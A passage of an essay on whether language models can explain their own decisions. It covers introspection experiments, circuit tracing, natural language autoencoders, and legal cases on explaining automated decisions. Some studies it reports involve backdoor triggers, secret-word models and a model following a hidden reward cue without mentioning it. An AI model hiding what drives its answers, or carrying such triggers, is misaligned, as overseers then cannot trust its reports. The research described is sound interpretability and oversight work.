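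In another setting, detecting a general disturbance may be enough for a model to answer correctly. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had been altered. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time. Half of the trials injected random patterns, so the model must have located at least 79 per cent of those. A simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1 per cent of the time. On an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to find, so reporting its location may require much less than a general ability to inspect a computation.

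Easy access to the trace does not guarantee a correct report either. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion weights whether anything had altered their computation, and none did better than chance. In two of the models, a classifier detected the alteration from the same activations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A model trained to report such alterations identified all 100 in a test and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one. Zou and colleagues succeeded with models of similar size, probably in part because they chose the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best.

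### Tests of privileged access

People usually want a model's own report because they expect it to contain something an outsider could not find out as easily. By Song and colleagues' definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. OLMo's reports of altered sentences barely meet this definition, if at all, since a low-compute classifier with a few hundred labelled examples did better.

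In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used models' behaviour to test for privileged access. They trained one model to predict facts about its own replies, such as whether it would continue a series with an even number. They trained a second model to predict the same facts about the first, then compared the two on new kinds of question. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions about it, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. The method failed for long outputs such as stories.

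The advantage has an alternative explanation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models with different training may differ in how well they can learn a given pattern of behaviour, so the first model may fit its own pattern better without introspecting. Training two similar models and testing each on both models' behaviour helps to distinguish the two explanations.

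*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. After reading a record of their own past behaviour, models made predictions that correlated at 0.19 with what they did next. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions about those models, based on the same records, correlated at 0.28.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its later behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is some evidence of self-knowledge. But models from different families may also favour different considerations, so a model's explanation could reveal its habits without the model inspecting the particular decision.

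*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a Llama model learned to describe features of its own activations from far fewer examples than a Qwen model needed to describe Llama's. This could be because Llama's activations are already in the format Llama uses.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict itself by internally working out its answer and then reading off the property it was asked about. This is feasible for one number but not for a story or a broad tendency. Such a method would give the model privileged access, because a different model cannot run the same computation, but it would not explain why the model gave that answer. For example, a lender's model could correctly predict that it will refuse an applicant without representing which part of her file caused the refusal.

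### Explanations that follow later training

A prediction about what would change a model's answer comes closer to an explanation, but training the model to make such predictions can also change its answers. The model may then learn to describe decisions it no longer makes, a risk that Cheah and colleagues also faced. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem and found, surprisingly, that a model's explanations can continue to match its decisions as they change.

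Guo and colleagues recorded whether removing a cue, such as a hint, changed Qwen3-8B's answers, and trained the model to state what would happen if the cue were removed. During this training they also penalised changes in its ordinary answers. Some answers changed anyway, so the original records were out of date. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints in exam questions, 82 per cent for judgements about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and 63 per cent for refusals. They call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, answers changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

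They also taught the model to answer nonsense questions without teaching it to explain those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint in 90.5 per cent of these cases. A model trained only on the original explanations predicted those effects no better than chance, so the coupled model had not just learned a general rule about hints.

Part of the reason may be that the explanation comes to use the same computation as the answer. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another and found that edits that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of grounding than a high score on a fixed set of explanations. However, each model learned about one kind of cue, and the question named it, whereas a refused applicant usually needs someone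 to tell her which detail to ask about.

### From detecting a state to explaining an answer

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for that word into the model's activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended.

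Claude's answer therefore depended on both the text and its earlier activations, as the experiment was designed to show. But Lindsey had inserted the word, so the injected pattern had not produced it. People in the choice blindness experiments made a similar mistake when they defended a photograph they had not picked. In Claude's case, the pattern was really there, but Claude was wrong about what it had done.

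The same gap would matter in a loan decision. Suppose a model assessing a file correctly reports that the concept of the applicant's religion is active in its processing. The concept may be active only because the file mentions a church, while the decision rests entirely on her debts, or it may have affected the decision. To find out, the lender would have to remove the mention of the church, or suppress the concept inside the network, and see whether the decision changes over repeated runs.

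## What researchers see, and miss, when they read a model's internals

Someone has to find the concept of religion inside a network before a lender can suppress it. Interpretability researchers search a model's activations for such concepts and try to work out how one leads to another. They do not rely on what the model writes about itself, so a plausible but false explanation from it can't mislead them. They might therefore be able to give the clear account that the model's own words do not.

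Anthropic published one of the most detailed attempts to read a model's internals in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

### How researchers trace an answer

The basic computing units of a network are its neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network, known as a sparse dictionary, to describe the same activity in new units called features. Training minimises this sum:

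reconstruction error + λ × activity penalty

The error measures how far the dictionary's output is from the original network's. The penalty rises as more features become active, and the number λ sets the balance between the error and the penalty. The dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average word or word fragment.

No term in that sum rewards features for matching human concepts, but many features match them anyway. Researchers discover these matches by reading the passages in which a feature is most active, and then label the feature with a name such as "Texas".

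Ameisen and colleagues also use their dictionary to replace part of the network. They call the result a replacement model and use it to draw a graph for a single prompt. Each link's strength is the activity of one feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to a later one. For example, if "Texas" has an activity of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the link contributes 1 to "say Austin". Researchers then drop the links and features that matter least and group similar features by hand.

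Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct link also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph describes the replacement model, but the test changed the original model, so a badly wrong graph would probably have failed it.

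### The addition case

When Haiku processes "36+59=", it runs two computations in parallel. One approximates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

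The model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do. Ameisen and colleagues show why it needs this step. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A feature that directly detected whether two digits add up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The wrong pairs use the same four contributions as the correct pairs, so the two wrong totals have the same sum as the two correct ones. If both correct pairs pass the threshold, at least one wrong pair must pass it too. The network therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits before it can work out the property of their sum.

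Suppressing features in the real model confirmed the graph's general structure, but not every prediction. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before and no carrying. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, a different process from the one by which it learned to do them.

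Haiku's explanation is partly true, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. It is also a good justification, because anyone can carry the 1 and confirm that the answer is 95. But as a description of how the network produced the answer, it includes a step for which the researchers found no evidence.

Tracing also revealed additions that few people would have thought to ask about. In a list of scientific references, the feature for 6 plus 9 was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998.

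In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, were active although the prompt never named it, and her pregnancy contributed most to their activation. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which points towards a bile duct disorder that the graph had shown as an alternative diagnosis. Haiku's own explanation also cited pre-eclampsia, so in this case it agreed with the trace on the main point.

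### What a trace leaves out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer language model, on prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement chose the same next word or word fragment half the time. For Haiku, the dictionary's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. To make a graph match the real model's output, researchers add "error nodes" that contain whatever the dictionary missed. Nobody can interpret these nodes or trace where they come from. In one example graph from the smaller model, features accounted for 80 per cent of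 the influence by a measure that gives partial credit, and 61 per cent by one that rewards complete explanations.

Error nodes can hide what researchers are looking for. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

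The graphs also don't explain how the model's attention heads move information around. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered B because a feature marked that option as correct, but not how the model identified it as correct. Similarly, a graph of a loan decision might show that the model relied on the line about credit use, but not why it relied on that line rather than the one about income.

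The graphs can also omit a cause when that cause is a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. If a name seems familiar but the model lacks the facts, it may make up an answer because those features were suppressed. The graphs show only active features, so a researcher has to suspect that an inactive feature matters before adding it.

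The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check what a feature does on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from sample texts alone, such as mistaking the feature for 6 plus 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They ask how much worse the labels must be for subjects like refusals, where no such check exists. Features also divide up concepts in unexpected ways. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

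A person reading a graph must accept further omissions. The standard pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

### Different descriptions of the same computation

Even if the replacement model had no error nodes and matched every output of the original model, it could still compute those outputs differently.

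Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example of a misleading simplification when they compared two kinds of dictionary on an analogy prompt (Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?). With a separate dictionary for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their preferred dictionary, whose features can act on many later layers at once, collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the layer-by-layer graph. If this reinforcement also occurs in the real network, the simpler graph is misleading about how the model works.

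Researchers describe even addition in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at the same time as Ameisen and colleagues, started from how language models represent numbers and described addition in terms of clock hands that go round every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as complementary to their own account, and concede that some of their less important features may be by-products of the clock-like pattern. The two accounts may well describe the same mechanism. In both, the network works out different aspects of the sum separately and combines them at the end, so neither supports Haiku's explanation about carrying.

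Interventions can rule out some rival descriptions, but they are imprecise. Researchers usually suppress several features at once and try different layers until they find the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction, and the differences grew over further layers. A test like the one with Dallas can therefore confirm that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step, but the finer details of a graph remain much less certain.

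### Putting activations into words

Reading a graph takes skill and an hour or two of work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train language models to do the reading instead. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study: a verbaliser, which writes a short description of an activation, and a reconstructor, which estimates the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back.

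The two parts first learn from summaries that Claude wrote when asked to guess what a model would be processing at a given point in a text. After that, training rewards the verbaliser only for how well the reconstructor does. The usual score is

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

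The descriptions have led to real discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions suggested well before the reply that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This clue led the researchers to the source of the behaviour, which is the sort of thing Amoore wants people to ask about. The source was faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

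In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own figure, and a traced graph supported this.

But many of the descriptions' claims are false. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that when the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions made claims about the text the model was reading, 64 per cent of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check anything important by another method.

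*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. But another language model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can get details wrong and still help identify the continuation. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave several invented names instead, but it was right that the passage was about somebody's real name.

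Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three smaller models, the rate rose as the reconstructions improved. They attribute part of the problem to the reward, which can fail to credit informative descriptions. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that rules out north and south is informative, but the remaining two directions still average to zero. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the description earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions that help to recover an activation from a noisy copy, which gives credit in such cases. This slowed the growth in false claims in all three models, but neither reward depends on whether the claims match the text.

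### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

Zhang and Turner tested how much the reconstruction score depends on whether the descriptions are true. They trained two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one using initial summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. The usual version scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.68. More than 90 per cent of the claims in the usual version's descriptions were implausible, compared with 99.3 per cent for the other version.

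Two very different descriptions can therefore pass the same test almost equally well. Zhang and Turner suggest that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few accurate words, particularly a correct quotation of the last word the model read, or that it learns to decode how the false claims vary with the text. Their result may not hold for larger models, whose descriptions are more accurate.

The training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12 per cent of the main training. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping to identify any activation.

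*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a paper from October 2026, gives a general reason to expect such results. A description can identify an internal state without being right about what the state does. Suppose a lender reads this description of an activation: "Text about a church; the model is marking the applicant down for her religion." The lender needs to know whether the model is penalizing the applicant for her religion, but the mention of a church may be enough for the reconstructor. The paper points out that a false statement with similar wording could score just as well.

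*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an earlier system of the same kind identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. The system's developer, Slava Chalnev, took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

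Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the descriptions capture more than a topic. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one activation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

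The October paper accepts that this connects the state to the choice, but denies that it shows the state is a belief about rewards. The state could equally represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs. This seems right, although someone who only wants to know whether the reward affected the answer doesn't need to settle what the state represents. They could also find out by deleting the hidden instruction, since Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without it. The experiment is delicate, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

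The paper recommends keeping the two halves of a description apart and treating any claim about what a state does as a hypothesis. A researcher could edit that claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can apply that change to the model and see whether its behaviour fits the claim. More troubling, according to the paper, is that independent evidence is scarcest where people most want these descriptions, such as when a model may be hiding its aims.

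One way to test whether a verbaliser merely rewrites what the model is reading is to use models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in tests on twelve such models, the verbaliser's descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. This is some evidence that the verbaliser does more than rewrite the text. But the secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow", and a verbaliser that picked up the hints could guess such words without finding them in the activation.

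In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbaliser describe how the altered model's activations differed from the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models. Subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove much of what both models represent about the text, so this is better evidence that the method can detect what training added. Recovering the word still does not explain why a model produced a particular output.

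### How much of a model to explain

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their goal was to "reverse engineer" how models work on the inside. A year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a more modest aim. They describe their verbaliser as a black box itself, recommend it for generating hypotheses, and judge it partly by whether it helps someone investigate a model, so a useful clue counts as a success even if no mechanism has been identified. Anthropic's researchers had not given up the older method, since they still used traced graphs to check the verbaliser's output.

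There are good practical reasons for this. Tracing takes skilled labour for each prompt and often fails. Descriptions are easier to use, but they also take a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (word fragments) for each activation, so it is impractical to cover every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The argument for the fuller aim is that descriptions leave things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their method gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. A description of the activations during "36+59" might mention that the answer ends in 5, but it would not show that the model runs two computations in parallel. They also worry that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods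 can detect it. A verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add inferences of its own, while a sparse dictionary is simpler and has less capacity to produce false content.

Lindsey and colleagues defend working from the bottom up because thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and they expect it to get harder as models become more capable. Simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it. They see their method as a stepping stone. Ameisen and colleagues want future versions to explain attention and to train directly for agreement with the original model's mechanisms.

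Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that models' mechanisms are very complicated, even behind simple answers. They suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe these mechanisms faithfully. Nobody could read such a graph as a whole, so even with better tools, people would still have to choose which parts to look at.

That choice is easier when someone has a particular question. If an applicant suspects that her religion counted against her, researchers can look for features related to religion and test only those. If nobody suspects anything, researchers need a method that can reveal a computation they had not thought to look for, as tracing did with the journal citation.

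## What explanation has been required of automated decisions

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much explanation people are owed before researchers understand how large networks produce their outputs. If Amoore is right, a clear-sighted account will never be possible. The disputes that courts and regulators have dealt with help show whether people can hold an institution to account with only a partial one.

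### Seeing inside a system

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system and still be unable to hold it to account. The ideal of transparency rests on the assumptions that anyone who sees how a system works will understand it, and that anyone who understands it can do something about it. Either assumption can be wrong, since a company can publish so much that nobody finds the important part, or change the system after publishing. Even people who fully understand a harm may have no power over those who caused it. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people, organisations and software that work together in it, rather than only inside it.

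Better disclosure can solve some of these problems but not the lack of power. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, therefore start with answerability, much as Bovens did. They determine what kind of explanation is needed by asking who must answer, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism.

The sociologist Daniel Neyland saw how hard it is to open an algorithm to scrutiny when he joined a project building video surveillance software for an airport and a train station. The software was supposed to alert security staff to things such as abandoned luggage, while showing them less footage and storing less of it. Its alerts came from if-then rules, which Neyland could read, but he could learn little from them about how the system would behave. The luggage detector kept mistaking glare on the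 airport's shiny floor for a bag, so the programmers had to change the code. Security staff complained that a cropped picture of a bag was no use unless they knew who had left it, so the developers added a tool that traced people's routes through the footage. This produced new data about passengers, despite the project's promise to reduce data.

Neyland reported to an ethics board on changes to the system, because a single audit would soon have been out of date. The board consisted of a member of the European Parliament, two data protection authorities, two privacy academics and two civil liberties campaigners. It asked whether the system needed much data in advance, whether it profiled people and how long it would keep a suspect's features. In response, the programmers prevented anyone from loading a person's measurements beforehand and made the system delete its descriptions of people along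 with the video.

The board got these changes without a full account of the software. But it relied on Neyland, who had spent a long time with the developers, and one board member asked how he could stay impartial. The board also had an easier task than most forums, because the system was still experimental and nobody was yet contesting a decision.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good.

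In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The agency added nothing to it, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision too, and the Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

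The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the law required so much. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Giving only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But an agency cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

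For the loan applicant with a score of 0.67, such an explanation could be one sentence. If her credit use had been 0.75 instead of 0.9, and everything else had stayed the same, her score would have been just under 0.60 and the lender would have approved her.

The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. The judges held that if the real assessment differed from the one CK was shown, the agency must explain the difference.

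They also tied the explanation to the purpose of letting people give their own view of a decision and contest it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, distinguish helping someone obtain a better decision next time, which assumes that the first decision was correct, from letting her appeal because it was wrong. A statement of what would have changed the result can serve either purpose. If an agency told CK that she would have passed at another address, it would be unreasonable to expect her to move to get a phone contract, but she would have a good reason to object to the use of her address.

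### Who checks the explanation

CK could not check such a statement herself because she could not run the agency's model. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union said she could check her personal data under a separate part of the law, and that the agency must explain what it had actually done. It did not give her a general right to the expert's full list.

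The ruling on trade secrets provides part of the missing check. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secret. The judges rejected this rule because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant might therefore receive a short explanation while an official with access to the formula checks whether it is true.

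This arrangement is sensible if the authority has the time and expertise to check. It also avoids having to choose between an explanation that CK can follow and one that an expert can test. Williams and colleagues cite a similar point by Joshua Kroll and others, that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

The phone operator made the final decision, but the credit agency knew how the score was calculated. If the law had treated only the operator's refusal as a decision, CK might have been entitled to an explanation only from a company that could not give one. An earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA addressed this problem, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Under that ruling, producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company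 "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The judgment did not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that such rulings also bind other national courts that face the same issue. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about its members' duties. Later that year noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group, published a decision against a company that had calculated a person's risk score and passed it on. The decision found that the company had broken the rules on automated decisions and had not given meaningful information about the logic involved.

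However, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that the right applies only after an actual automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and that the possibility of harm is not enough. Someone who wants to know how an agency scores her before she applies for a loan may therefore have to wait until a lender refuses her.

### Houston teachers and scores they could not check

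Houston's school district used a statistical model called EVAAS to judge its teachers, and a low score could contribute to a teacher losing her job. The model estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved in tests compared with pupils across Texas. In a much simplified version, a teacher whose pupils gained 7 points when the average gain was 10 would score 3 below average. SAS, the company that ran the model, kept the equations and source code secret.

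In 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued. One of their claims was that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before a government takes away something a person is entitled to, such as certain jobs. Teachers received their scores and general information about the method, but they wanted enough detail to check whether the scores were right.

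The district admitted that mistakes could happen, but told teachers it would not promptly correct an individual score, because doing so would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. This would be expensive and could change everyone else's score. In a 2017 ruling, federal judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". He found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and let the due process claim go to trial.

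The judge did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public body makes important employment decisions with a secret method that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. A few months later the district settled. It agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

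A formula would have been too much for CK, but it was part of what these teachers lacked. They did not all need to understand it, since a union can hire a statistician to recalculate a score. The right level of detail depends on who will use the explanation, as Müller's account of opacity suggests, and a group can often use more detail than one person can.

Smith also rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for policy. The Constitution lets governments use crude measures. A teacher might therefore have confirmed every step of the calculation and still had no remedy if her score was a poor measure of how well she taught. An explanation of the calculation would have helped her challenge a mistake in it, but not the decision to judge teachers this way.

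### England's A-level grades in 2020

In the next case, the method was public. Because of the pandemic, England cancelled its 2020 A-level exams, which largely decide which universities students can attend. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, thought the teachers' grades were too generous overall, so it used a statistical model to produce the official ones.

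For most larger classes, the model started with the grades that the school's earlier students had received in the subject. It then adjusted them for differences between the earlier students and the current ones:

expected share at a grade = past share + r × (predicted share for current students − predicted share for past students)

The predictions came from the national relationship between students' earlier exam results and their A-level grades, and r was the share of current students whose earlier results were available. Suppose 20 per cent of a school's past students got an A or better, and the national relationship predicted 25 per cent for those students and 30 per cent for the current ones. If r is 1, the formula gives 20 + (30 − 25), or 25 per cent. In a class of 20, the top five students in the teacher's ranking would get an A or better. The sixth would get a lower grade, however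 good she was. A later step adjusted the results to fit national standards.

Small classes were treated differently because they had too little data for reliable statistics. Students in the smallest classes received the grades their teachers had given them. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students benefited from this exception more often.

Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day students got their results. The model had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades. A student could learn why her grade was lower than the one her teacher had given, and the reason was often that students in earlier years had done less well. Only her school could appeal, and only on limited grounds, such as the use of wrong data. Students protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and students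 received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28 to about 38 per cent.

The published account of the method, together with the results, gave students enough information to object to it. The account showed that a student's grade depended on her place in a ranking and on the records of people she had never met, and that there was no exam in which she could prove the model wrong. Checking Ofqual's arithmetic, as the Houston teachers wanted to do with SAS's, would not have helped her.

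Amoore commented on the protests two days after the reversal in the Guardian article *Why "Ditch the Algorithm" Is the Future of Political Protest*. In her view, the students were refusing to let a model limit their futures on the basis of past data, not just asking for a more accurate model. This fits the case well, because the objectionable part was a choice about how to use past students' results, and anyone could describe that choice without a full account of the system.

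Disclosure helped the students, though, as it did in Foxglove's challenge to the visa algorithm. Without it, they would have known that their grades had fallen but would have found it harder to say what was wrong with the method. The case also suggests an answer to Gilbert's objection that Amoore neglects the effects of algorithms. The students began with the effects, traced them to a design choice, and directed their complaint at a minister who could reverse the result. Few people refused a loan, however, have thousands of others in the same position, with the same deadline, to protest with.

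The remedy relied on teachers' predictions, which came from private judgements that were harder to inspect than Ofqual's formula. Nobody had to explain the predictions to each student, and students who gained a university place had little reason to complain. Proponents of the equal opacity argument could fairly say that the public had replaced an open method with a more opaque human one. But the students wanted transparency less than they wanted someone to judge their own work, which a teacher had at least seen.

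### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend. The law also shows that a government can routinely require human decision-makers to give reasons.

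The official commentary on the rule requires little detail. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. But the reasons must be the actual ones, so the explanation has to be faithful even when it seems implausible. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to say so, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

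Lenders have some choice about which reasons count as the main ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she did worst. In the small credit model, the two methods could give different reasons. The figures below show how much each fact adds to the sum behind the score, so a higher number is worse. The averages are invented.

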